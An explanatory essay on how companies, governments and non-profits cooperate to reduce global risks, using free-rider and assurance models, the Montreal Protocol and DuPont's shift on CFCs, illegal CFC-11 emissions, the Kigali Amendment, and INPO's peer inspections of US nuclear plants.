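# How business, governments and non-profits work together to reduce global risks

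## Why business, governments and non-profits act together on global risks

A global risk is a possible event that would do serious harm across many countries, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or the loss of the ozone layer. Companies, governments and non-profits often try to reduce such risks together, because many of them arise inside private firms, cross borders and fall on people who never agreed to bear them. Some scholars use narrower terms. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) defines a risk as globally catastrophic if it could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population, and as existential if it could end humanity or permanently cut short its progress.

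A survey first published in 2019 found no central body with the power to foresee catastrophic risks or coordinate the response to them. Treaties cover some of these risks, but they often lack clear means of enforcement, and their resources vary widely. The organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and €70 million a year. The convention against biological weapons had a three-person support unit and no verification system. Research institutes and science academies helped it follow new developments in biology.

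Multistakeholder governance means making or carrying out decisions through a body in which governments, companies and non-profits all take part. In a public-private partnership, governments and companies share the funding, work or risk of a public task. An arrangement can be both, such as a fund that buys vaccines with public and private money and has all three sectors on its board.

Consultation gives outsiders much less power than a share in the decision. A ministry that invites comments on a draft law hears from stakeholders (the people and organisations with an interest in the outcome) and then decides alone. In the International Labour Organization, which sets labour standards, delegates of employers and workers vote alongside governments. When stakeholders decide as well as advise, somebody has to choose which firms and charities take part, and there is no generally accepted procedure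 for choosing them.

### Where the approach came from

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments recognised nine "major groups", including business, trade unions, farmers and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), as participants in the United Nations' work on the environment and development. In addition to the text that governments negotiated, the follow-up summit in Johannesburg in 2002 produced partnerships in which companies, NGOs and governments promised to carry out particular parts of the programme together.

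The World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, considered who should run the internet. At the urging of the United States, the Tunis meeting left ICANN, a private non-profit corporation, in charge of managing internet names and addresses. In 2010 the World Economic Forum, the foundation behind the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, published a 600-page plan to rebuild much of global governance on multistakeholder lines. About 750 experts in sixty task forces worked on the plan. The multistakeholder approach has had opponents throughout, who say that multistakeholder bodies favour large corporations.

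### What each sector has and lacks

Companies own most of the technology that creates or reduces modern risks, along with the data about it and much of the money. But their owners expect a return, and a firm that pays for a precaution its rivals skip has higher costs than they do. Outsiders also put little trust in a firm's own claim that it is behaving safely. The legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal mapped dozens of voluntary codes for business and concluded in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2010) that schemes run by firms alone lack the credibility that outside scrutiny brings.

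Only governments can compel and tax, but their authority stops at the border, and elections pull their attention towards the near future. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed sixteen people who had worked on policy for artificial intelligence or biotechnology, and heard about both limits. A senior epidemiologist said public health agencies struggle to secure steady funding because each emergency looks like an unpredictable exception. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who only have time for the next thing. The director of an NGO pointed out that if one country regulates a risky technology on its own, businesses may simply move elsewhere.

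Non-profits can take a longer view than businesses or governments. They can also bring rival firms together because they don't compete with them. But they cannot compel anyone to act, and they depend on donors, whose interests may change. Abbott and Snidal add that NGOs writing codes alone have a weak claim to represent the world and lack the operational capacity to ensure that the codes are carried out. In their assessment, schemes that join firms and NGOs do better but still lack the resources and legitimacy of states.

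The sectors might want to work together because each has something the others need, but this doesn't explain why they so often fail to.

### Ten firms and one safeguard

Some joint work rewards each member directly. In *Why a multistakeholder approach is essential to our risk resiliency* (2019), Børge Brende, then president of the World Economic Forum, made the Forum's case and pointed to a centre that works with the US government and warns its member financial companies of cyberattacks. A bank that stays out misses the warnings, so it has a good reason to join. Reducing a global risk is usually harder, because safety is a global public good, a benefit that reaches everyone whether or not they paid for it.

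Suppose ten firms run the same kind of hazardous plant, and each can spend $10m on a safeguard. Every safeguard saves each of the ten firms $3m, perhaps by preventing accidents that would shut the whole industry, and saves the public $10m. A firm that acts alone spends $10m to save $3m, so it loses $7m. If all ten act, each spends $10m to save $30m and comes out $20m ahead. A firm that abstains while the other nine act does even better, because it saves $27m and pays nothing.

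If *k* other firms act, a firm that joins them ends with 3(*k* + 1) − 10, or 3*k* − 7, million dollars, and a firm that abstains ends with 3*k* million. Abstaining is therefore worth $7m more whatever the others do. If all ten firms reason this way, none installs anything. Each forgoes the $20m it would have gained had all ten acted, and the public forgoes $100m. Economists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and the behavior it produces free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because a firm that is certain the other nine will act still gains by letting them pay.

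A penalty of more than $7m for abstaining makes acting the better choice. At $8m, a firm that abstains ends with 3*k* − 8 and one that acts with 3*k* − 7. A reward of $8m for acting has the same effect, and the public can afford it, since ten rewards cost $80m and buy $100m of safety. Firms can also bind themselves by each depositing $8m with a trustee, who keeps the money of any firm that fails an inspection. Each promise to act then becomes a credible commitment, one that others can rely on because breaking it would cost the firm more than keeping it. But a firm can refuse to pay the deposit and free ride on those that do, so a government's power to compel matters most here.

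The example becomes an assurance problem if the safeguard works only when all ten firms adopt it, and then saves each of them $30m. If everyone acts, each firm again gains $20m. If even one abstains, the other nine each lose their $10m and the abstainer gains nothing. No firm can profit from the efforts of the rest, so each wants to act provided that the others do.

| Other firms that act | Free riding: firm acts | Free riding: firm abstains | Assurance: firm acts | Assurance: firm abstains |
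|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$7m | $0 | −$10m | $0 |
| 3 | $2m | $9m | −$10m | $0 |
| 8 | $17m | $24m | −$10m | $0 |
| 9 | $20m | $27m | $20m | $0 |

Firms can solve an assurance problem without penalties, but they may need a great deal of confidence in one another. A firm gains on average from acting only if the chance that all nine others will act exceeds one in three. If the nine decide independently, each must be about 89 per cent likely to act to reach that threshold. Anything that lets firms see what the others have done helps, including a third-party audit, in which someone independent of an organisation checks its compliance. A non-profit can provide such an audit even if it has no power to punish anyone.

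Countries' preferences can turn a problem of defection into one of coordination. *Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, considers countries that would each prefer to do their part on climate change as long as most others do theirs. These countries are less tempted to defect, but they still need to coordinate to reach the better of two stable outcomes.

### The threat of regulation

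Firms have a reason to act voluntarily if they expect the government to regulate them otherwise. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements between regulators and polluters in which this threat leads polluters to negotiate. Such agreements may lower costs for both sides, since firms can choose cheaper methods and the regulator has less to administer.

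In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) looked at the same bargain from the consumers' side. Lobbying for a law takes money and effort, so if firms voluntarily clean up enough, consumers may have too little to gain from lobbying. Using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of a law, they found that a greater threat led firms in the United States to release smaller amounts of toxic chemicals. The measure is imperfect because members of conservation groups are also customers, and firms may have cleaned up to please them as much as to forestall a law.

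Even when a threat covers a whole industry, single firms may still free ride, a problem that *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) examines. In the first version of the ten-firm example, a government could announce a rule that will cost every firm $12m unless at least eight install the safeguard. Once exactly eight have done so, none of them will back out, because that would save the firm $7m but trigger the $12m cost. The two that held out pay nothing and gain $24m each, while the other eight gain $14m each. The threat also creates an assurance problem, since a firm that expects fewer than seven others to act has no reason to spend anything.

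Scholars still disagree about how far voluntary action depends on the threat of regulation. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018), a review of the field, cites several who hold that voluntary approaches are most likely to work when backed by a strong threat. Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists who studied toxic releases, later suggested in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has already ruled out an environmental tax. In that case the agreement is a weak substitute for a policy the government could not pass, and firms have little to fear from ignoring it. What to expect of a pledge therefore depends on whether firms believe a law is coming.

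### How many have to take part

Countries face the same choices as the ten firms. The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by how many countries must contribute to them, as Anomaly (2009) explains in a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*. A "single best effort" can supply some goods, such as a system to deflect an asteroid. "Weakest link" goods need every country, like the safeguard that all ten firms must adopt. Eradicating polio is an example, because the disease remains a danger to every country while it survives in any. "Aggregate effort" goods, such as a stable climate, fall between these two types and depend on the sum of what most countries do. Cutting emissions resembles the safeguard that each firm is tempted not to adopt.

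One country acting alone could prevent some global disasters, but it is not clear that any country would do so without international cooperation. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, an article in Resources, argues that one country would willingly pay to deflect an asteroid certain to strike in 25 years, even without such cooperation. Anomaly is more cautious, because leaders would rather let another country that can afford it pay. The first argument depends largely on the strike being certain. When a disaster is only possible, each capable country can wait longer for another to pay.

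Anomaly also objects that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good too far, for example by applying it to a worldwide ban on human genetic enhancement. The framework fits outcomes that everyone recognises as beneficial. When parties dispute whether a technology is dangerous at all, they disagree about the payoffs, and a penalty or an audit cannot settle that disagreement.

### Many centres of authority

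The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, disagreed that free riding is as strong as the arithmetic implies, which would mean that only a world authority could deal with global risks. *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Ostrom, 2009) points out that the prediction of no cooperation assumes people decide separately, never talk to one another and have no one to enforce what they agree. These assumptions often don't hold for real groups. In fieldwork and laboratory experiments, researchers found a good deal of free riding, but also far more cooperation than the theory allowed. Cooperation was more likely where people had reliable information, cared about their reputations, could talk to at least some of the others and knew that someone was checking.

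Ostrom and two colleagues studied 178 groups of forest users in twelve countries. Regular monitoring by the group itself was associated with better forest conditions, and it mattered more than the group's formal organisation, its dependence on the forest or the strength of its social ties.

Ostrom used such findings to argue for a polycentric order, in which many centres of authority act independently but adjust to each other under shared general rules. Cities, states and firms need not wait for a global treaty to cut emissions, since some of the benefits, such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills, come to them directly. They can also learn from each other's mistakes. Ostrom also noted that production may move to places with laxer rules, which she called leakage, and that checks may be poor. One study of 93 projects that earned credits for cutting emissions found that most of the consultants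 who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each.

The doubtful part of the argument is applying lessons from forests to the atmosphere. Villagers who share a forest can watch one another more easily than a chemical company in Europe can watch a competitor in Asia. Ostrom granted that small shared resources are much easier to manage than global ones, and she argued for many centres of decision-making partly because global talks were moving slowly.

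Abbott and Snidal call the role of states and international organisations in such a system "orchestration", which means bringing together private actors and supporting and steering them towards public goals instead of regulating firms directly. Directive orchestration uses leverage. For example, the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to business, makes its loans conditional on environmental and social standards. Facilitative orchestration is gentler. The UN Environment Programme helped to found the Global Reporting Initiative, a set of standards for company reports on social and environmental matters, then endorsed and funded it but left firms and NGOs to govern it.

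Abbott and Snidal are concerned with codes that address problems like the first version of the ten-firm example. A firm gains more from adopting a technical standard, such as a common size for shipping containers, when more firms already use it, but a code that requires costly restraint doesn't offer this incentive to join. Where several codes compete, a firm can sign the least strict one, and customers struggle to tell good codes from bad. Orchestration could help by giving the stricter codes public backing, but Abbott and Snidal found far too little orchestration. They expected that in many areas the whole system could only lessen the failures of ordinary regulation.

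### What policymakers expect

Nathan and Hyams interviewed sixteen people from late 2019 into 2020, as Covid-19 was beginning to spread. They included officials of the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and civil society. Most doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a catastrophe. In early 2020, a UN specialist in health security said of pandemics, "If a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late." Several expected governments to act only after a disaster, as the United States did on terrorism after September 2001.

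The interviewees mostly placed their hopes outside government, in codes of conduct, scientific norms, investors' decisions and new forums where scientists and regulators could meet. They also believed that individuals could achieve a good deal within government. One interviewee had helped a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which released a significant sum for ethics research. Hardly any of them mentioned new public institutions, such as a commissioner for future generations.

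Nathan and Hyams therefore distinguish risks that go unmanaged because busy officials overlook them from risks that go unmanaged because states are competing for wealth or military advantage. An outside group with a well-prepared proposal can make a difference with the first kind, but persuasion does little against the second. The interviews are good evidence of how some insiders think but weaker evidence of what works. The researchers found the sixteen interviewees through trusted contacts and then through the interviewees' own contacts, and do not claim that they represent policymakers in general. Officials may also find it easier to recommend reforms that don't change their own institutions.

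### Six questions to ask of any case

Theory can predict which obstacles are likely, but it cannot show whether a particular group of companies, governments and non-profits overcame them. Asking the same six questions about each case makes it possible to compare very different arrangements.

1. Who started it? A scheme that firms launch to head off a law may differ from one that a charity or a government proposes.
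2. What did each sector bring? A partner that adds no money, knowledge or authority may be there for show.
3. What did each stand to gain or lose? The answer indicates whether the parties faced a temptation to free ride or only needed assurance about each other.
4. How did anyone check compliance? Possible answers run from a firm's own report to an audit by an independent inspector with penalties behind it.
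5. What resulted? Meetings held and pledges signed count for less than a change in behaviour, and that counts for less than a fall in the risk.
6. What would probably have happened otherwise? This is the counterfactual, and it is the hardest of the six. Firms that join a safety scheme may have been safer than their rivals beforehand, a selection effect that can make a useless scheme look successful. For a catastrophe that has never occurred, its absence is poor evidence that anybody prevented it.

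## The ozone layer and the chemical industry

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Every member state of the United Nations has joined it. The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids for electronics because they are stable, non-flammable and barely toxic. A few companies made most CFCs. The largest, the American firm DuPont, resisted limits for more than a decade before supporting them.

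### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would destroy ozone. The gases don't break down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to another oxygen atom and then repeats the process, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

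DuPont began investing in basic ozone science in 1972 and helped to form a panel through which producers funded research together (Smith 1998, *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*). In newspaper advertisements in 1975, it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It also attacked the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone. *Du Pont*, a hostile history by Greenpeace, quotes one dismissal of the hypothesis as "a science fiction tale" and a 1979 company statement that nobody had ever detected any ozone depletion. That statement was fair at the time, because the case against CFCs still rested on laboratory chemistry and computer models.

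The US Congress opened hearings before the end of 1974. Pielke recounts in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Congress dealt first with "nonessential uses", for which manufacturers already had substitutes. Many shoppers had already stopped buying CFC sprays, so the industry had less to lose when federal agencies banned most of them in 1978. Other uses of CFCs kept growing.

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that CFCs leaking from refrigerators and other products endangered the public. The same year DuPont led the creation of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, did not act on the finding, and DuPont suspended its research on substitutes. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, then sued the EPA. *Clean Air Warrior*, NRDC's own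 account, says the settlement required the agency to decide on domestic CFC production by 1986.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". In September 1986 the Alliance announced that it would support international limits on the growth of CFC production. DuPont took the same position and said that it could supply substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

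Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. DuPont considered this sufficient. Three senators asked the company to keep its 1975 promise, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March a panel of scientists convened by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the populated northern latitudes, by roughly 2 to 3 per cent since 1969. Nine days later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

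### How the treaty works

Each party must cut its production and consumption of the listed chemicals on a fixed schedule. Negotiators expected to revise the schedules, so they allowed a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed without each country having to ratify the change. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

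Poorer countries had contributed little to ozone depletion, and China and India refused to join a treaty that would make refrigeration more expensive for them. In 1990 the parties therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. A committee with equal numbers of members from rich and poor countries controls the money. Four international bodies, including the World Bank and the UN Development Programme, carry out most of the projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*.

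Governments also needed to know which uses of CFCs industry could give up, and by when. Producers and their customers knew most about this, but they had an interest in saying that a change would be slow and expensive. The parties to the Montreal Protocol therefore set up the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), whose committees bring engineers from companies together with officials and academics to judge which substitutes are ready. The panel advises governments, which make the decisions. It also reviews requests for exemptions, such as the one that let makers of asthma inhalers use CFCs for years after the general phase-out.

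The electronics industry shows why involving companies that used CFCs could speed up the phase-out. Manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent, partly because US military specifications called for it. Engineers from several large users, which had no CFC sales to protect, compared alternatives on the Montreal Protocol's solvents committee. In 1989, AT&T, Northern Telecom and other firms founded a cooperative with the EPA's help to share what they learned. The military changed its specifications after joint tests. Some firms found they could clean with water, or solder in a way that needed no cleaning, and saved money.

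Producers' interests are harder to keep out of such panels. The 2026 scientific assessment's author list, published by the US atmospheric agency NOAA, includes a TEAP member from the trade association for air-conditioning and refrigeration companies. Including members with different commercial interests offers some protection, because if a solvent maker claims that no substitute exists, a rival can challenge the claim.

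The parties check compliance mainly through governments' own annual reports of production, imports and exports. The treaty has no inspectors who can enter a factory unannounced. A committee of ten parties examines shortfalls and usually negotiates a plan to correct them. Countries that cooperate can receive aid, and the loss of treaty privileges is a last resort.

### How the trade ban made joining pay

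The protocol bans its parties from trading CFCs with countries that have not joined, and it extended the ban to products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that has not joined is exempt only if it shows that it meets the protocol's limits.

Suppose the ten firms in the earlier example are countries, each deciding whether to spend $10m on giving up CFCs. As before, each country that does so saves every country, including itself, $3m. Suppose also that countries that give up CFCs refuse to trade with those that don't, and that each lost trading partner costs a country $2m. If *k* others give up CFCs, a country that keeps using them ends with 3*k* − 2*k* = *k* million dollars. A country that gives them up loses trade with the 9 − *k* that don't, so it ends with 3*k* − 7 − 2(9 − *k*) = 5*k* − 25 million dollars.

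| Other countries that join | Country joins | Country stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$25m | $0 |
| 6 | $5m | $6m |
| 7 | $10m | $7m |
| 9 | $20m | $9m |

Under the ban, a country gains by joining once seven others have joined. This turns the free-rider problem into an assurance problem with two stable outcomes, one where every country joins and one where none does. A country that joined first would do very badly, so the ban alone cannot get a treaty started.

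The negotiators dealt with this by having the protocol take effect only after eleven countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. In the example, a threshold of eight countries would solve the same problem. If fewer than eight sign, no signatory has to pay anything. If eight or more sign, each is better off than if it had stayed out.

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of a trade ban was credible, even though a ban also hurts the countries that impose it. Without the ban, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty. Members would then have lost business and some of the benefit of their own cuts, so they had good reason to enforce the ban.

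The ban's effect is difficult to measure because countries that joined to avoid it never faced it. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances and had been building up its own CFC industry, joined in 1992, and writers on the treaty often cite it as a country that the ban persuaded. China and India joined only after the parties had promised money, so the ban alone was evidently not enough for them, although it may have led them to accept a smaller sum.

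### What the United States expected to gain

The EPA estimated that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would bring the United States a net benefit at home, as both Barrett and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein report. Legal Planet (2019), a law blog, instead describes ozone depletion as a problem in which each state's cuts bring net benefits to the world but net costs at home.

| US action, in billions of 1985 dollars | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net benefits |
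|---|---|---|---|
| With the other parties to the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Alone | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |

The agency expected most of the benefit to come from preventing skin-cancer deaths over more than a century, so the totals depend heavily on the value it placed on a life and how far it discounted the future. But the estimated benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the costs, so acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the estimates contained large errors. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2008) compares the treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the United States rejected, and attributes the difference largely to perceived costs and benefits. It concludes that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for some nations, including the United States, even if nobody else did.

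The trade ban and the fund therefore mattered most for countries with less to gain or less money to spend. The United States still had reason to want a treaty, because other countries' participation more than doubled its benefits without raising its costs.

Pielke (2012) published a critique accusing Sunstein of rewriting history by reducing a long political struggle to a cost-benefit calculation. The dates support part of this complaint. The EPA completed its full analysis after the treaty was signed, and federal agencies had banned most CFC sprays nine years before the signing without any comparable figures. But White House economists reached a similar conclusion during the 1987 negotiations, which helped the treaty's supporters defeat opponents inside the Reagan administration. The figures are better evidence of why the government held to its position than of how the issue came to the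 government's attention.

### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont accepted international limits on CFCs in 1986 and decided in 1988 to stop producing them. The same explanation does not fit both decisions. Smith rules out a change of leadership as the cause of the shift in strategy, because the company's management stayed the same throughout.

Scientific evidence explains the second decision well. On 4 March 1988 DuPont refused to stop making CFCs, and on 24 March it agreed to stop. The main event in between was the report on ozone loss. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, had worked with the panel and could vouch for its findings to the executives. Evidence explains less of the shift in 1986. Scientists had discovered the ozone hole by then, but they did not establish that chlorine from CFCs caused it until they flew instruments through it in August and September 1987.

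Expected regulation better explains what the firms did in 1986. The EPA was under a legal deadline, and a ban only in the United States would have put American producers and their customers at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. A treaty would bind those competitors too. NRDC, which had brought the lawsuit, says the Reagan administration reasoned the same way. The threat of regulation led the firms to ask for wider regulation rather than offer a voluntary commitment in its place.

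Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put more weight on profit. They argue that DuPont's pursuit of its economic interests, the political impact of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic rules together shaped the treaty. According to Smith, the patents on CFCs had expired in the 1940s, and production was becoming less profitable. Substitutes could open a new market that only a few firms had the chemical expertise to enter.

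DuPont's support for regulation is hard to explain by profit alone, because the substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs and customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs remained legal. DuPont had stopped developing them in the early 1980s, when it no longer expected a law. Once regulation looked likely, profit gave the company a reason to welcome it. CFCs also made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, so the company could afford to lose them.

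The liability explanation has the least direct support. A plaintiff would have struggled to link one person's cancer to one firm's gases, and DuPont publicly cited the science in 1988 to explain its decision. Still, executives may well have feared lawsuits over skin cancer, especially after the company had publicly promised to act on the evidence. Environmental groups had more influence, but mostly indirectly. They encouraged consumers to give up spray cans, and NRDC's lawsuit revived the threat of regulation after the government had let it lapse.

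The record therefore supports a combination of causes. In 1986, an international agreement was attractive to DuPont because regulation seemed likely and the company could sell substitutes. By March 1988 the treaty had guaranteed a market for those substitutes, which made it much cheaper for DuPont to act on the new evidence.

### The CFC-11 emissions

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, while governments were reporting almost no production. Other gases that arrived with the CFC-11 at an observatory in Hawaii pointed to a source in eastern Asia.

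The Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-profit, sent researchers to question Chinese manufacturers of insulating foam. In July 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Journalists also investigated, and The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* summed up their work as a whodunnit in which many clues pointed to China.

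In 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues confirmed this using atmospheric measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island. They traced the polluted air back along the winds and found that emissions from eastern China had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from much of the rest of the world, so the source of the remainder is uncertain.

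Only China's government had the power to close the illegal production sites. It did so, inspected foam makers and prosecuted some offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise, and scientists concluded in 2021 that the world had probably avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. For several years, the treaty's reporting system had missed thousands of tonnes of illegal production, which independent scientists detected and a non-profit traced to its users.

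The parties have not closed the monitoring gap. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reports that the parties discussed new stations in poorly covered regions at their November 2026 meeting but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries. They also considered HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas whose measured emissions also exceed what countries report. They encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

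### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent, with final deadlines between 2036 and 2047 depending on the country. By October 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The secretariat projects that the cuts will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

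The companies again had substitutes to sell. DuPont had been the first to make many HFCs, and Chemours, its successor in the business, sells the chemicals that replace them. Courthouse News reported that an American trade association for makers of cooling equipment joined 35 other industry and environmental organisations in petitioning the EPA to phase down HFCs. A producer that favours a phase-out may still try to influence which substitute is adopted. The Intercept (2018) described how Chemours sought the EPA's help against natural refrigerants, which compete with its own products.

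Funding is now a greater obstacle than industry's opposition. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the negotiations that TEAP estimated the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.23bn and $1.69bn for 2027 to 2029. The parties settled on $695m, of which $335m was left over from earlier years. The total is little more than half of TEAP's lowest estimate, though the secretariat calls it adequate.

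### Recovery, and what would have happened otherwise

Ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 international scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies remain in place. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

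The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the long-term trend. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica and still expects recovery later this century. If chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 peak, the same weather would have produced a hole one to two million square miles larger.

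Under an exemption in the treaty, companies may still make ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6 per cent of production leaks, compared with 0.5 per cent in their reference case. If leakage continues at this rate, it could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

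In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065. The simulation estimates the danger rather than the treaty's effect, because some countries would have acted without the treaty. The United States had reason to, judging by the EPA's figures. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s were consistent with each pursuing its own interest, and that the protocol at first mostly recorded what they were willing to do anyway. Their argument is plausible for rich countries in the first few years, but much less so for the later phase-out in developing countries, many of which received money to make the change and faced a trade ban if they stayed outside the protocol.

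## Nuclear plant operators who inspect each other

The Montreal Protocol relies mostly on governments' own reports, but the companies that run American nuclear power plants send experts to inspect one another. They began after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused part of a reactor's core to melt. That October, a presidential commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit which they fund and whose board is made up mostly of their chief executives.

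Each utility had a reason to care about the others' safety, because an accident at one plant could lead the public or the government to close them all. In 2010 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and found that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. Before Three Mile Island, the utilities had mostly kept to themselves. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how poor their safety practices had been and how much INPO changed them.

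Although the utilities share a danger, each is tempted to free ride, like the firms in the first version of the ten-firm example. INPO lets the utilities see which of them are careless, and its members have found ways to penalize carelessness.

Safety measures also pay for themselves more often than in the example. Jeff Place, an INPO executive quoted in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10m. If a $10m safeguard prevented two such shutdowns, the firm that installed it would gain about $10m, whatever other firms did.

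### An inspection, step by step

In 2010, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. According to the oil spill commission, a team had about 20 members, none of whom inspected their own company. Roughly a third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only.

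The team first spent two weeks analysing data from the plant, then two weeks on site. They watched crews at work, tested operators in a control-room simulator, and examined maintenance, training and how well the plant found and corrected its own faults. They avoided checklists, which might have encouraged managers to tick boxes. They spent another week writing the report and sometimes one more going through it with INPO's president. The plant then had to say how it would fix each problem, and INPO could arrange for other utilities to help. INPO passed useful lessons to the whole industry without naming the plant.

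INPO also graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. About 40 per cent of plants got a 1, between 40 and 50 per cent a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, and INPO had last given one in the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

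The grades affected what utilities paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the plant owners jointly own, covers damage to their plants and the cost of interruptions. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies, and it charged plants with top grades less. It also required every owner to belong to INPO or show that its plants had equally good oversight. No owner had ever left INPO, and one that did would probably have lost its insurance, so owners had little real choice about membership even though it was formally voluntary.

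Federal law gives the utilities a second financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator must help pay compensation if the damages from a major accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance, as Reddy explains in an essay on insurance for AI.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, carries out its own inspections and can shut down a plant. INPO met with the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. The NRC also relies on INPO to accredit training programmes. A utility that ignored its peers therefore risked attracting the NRC's attention.

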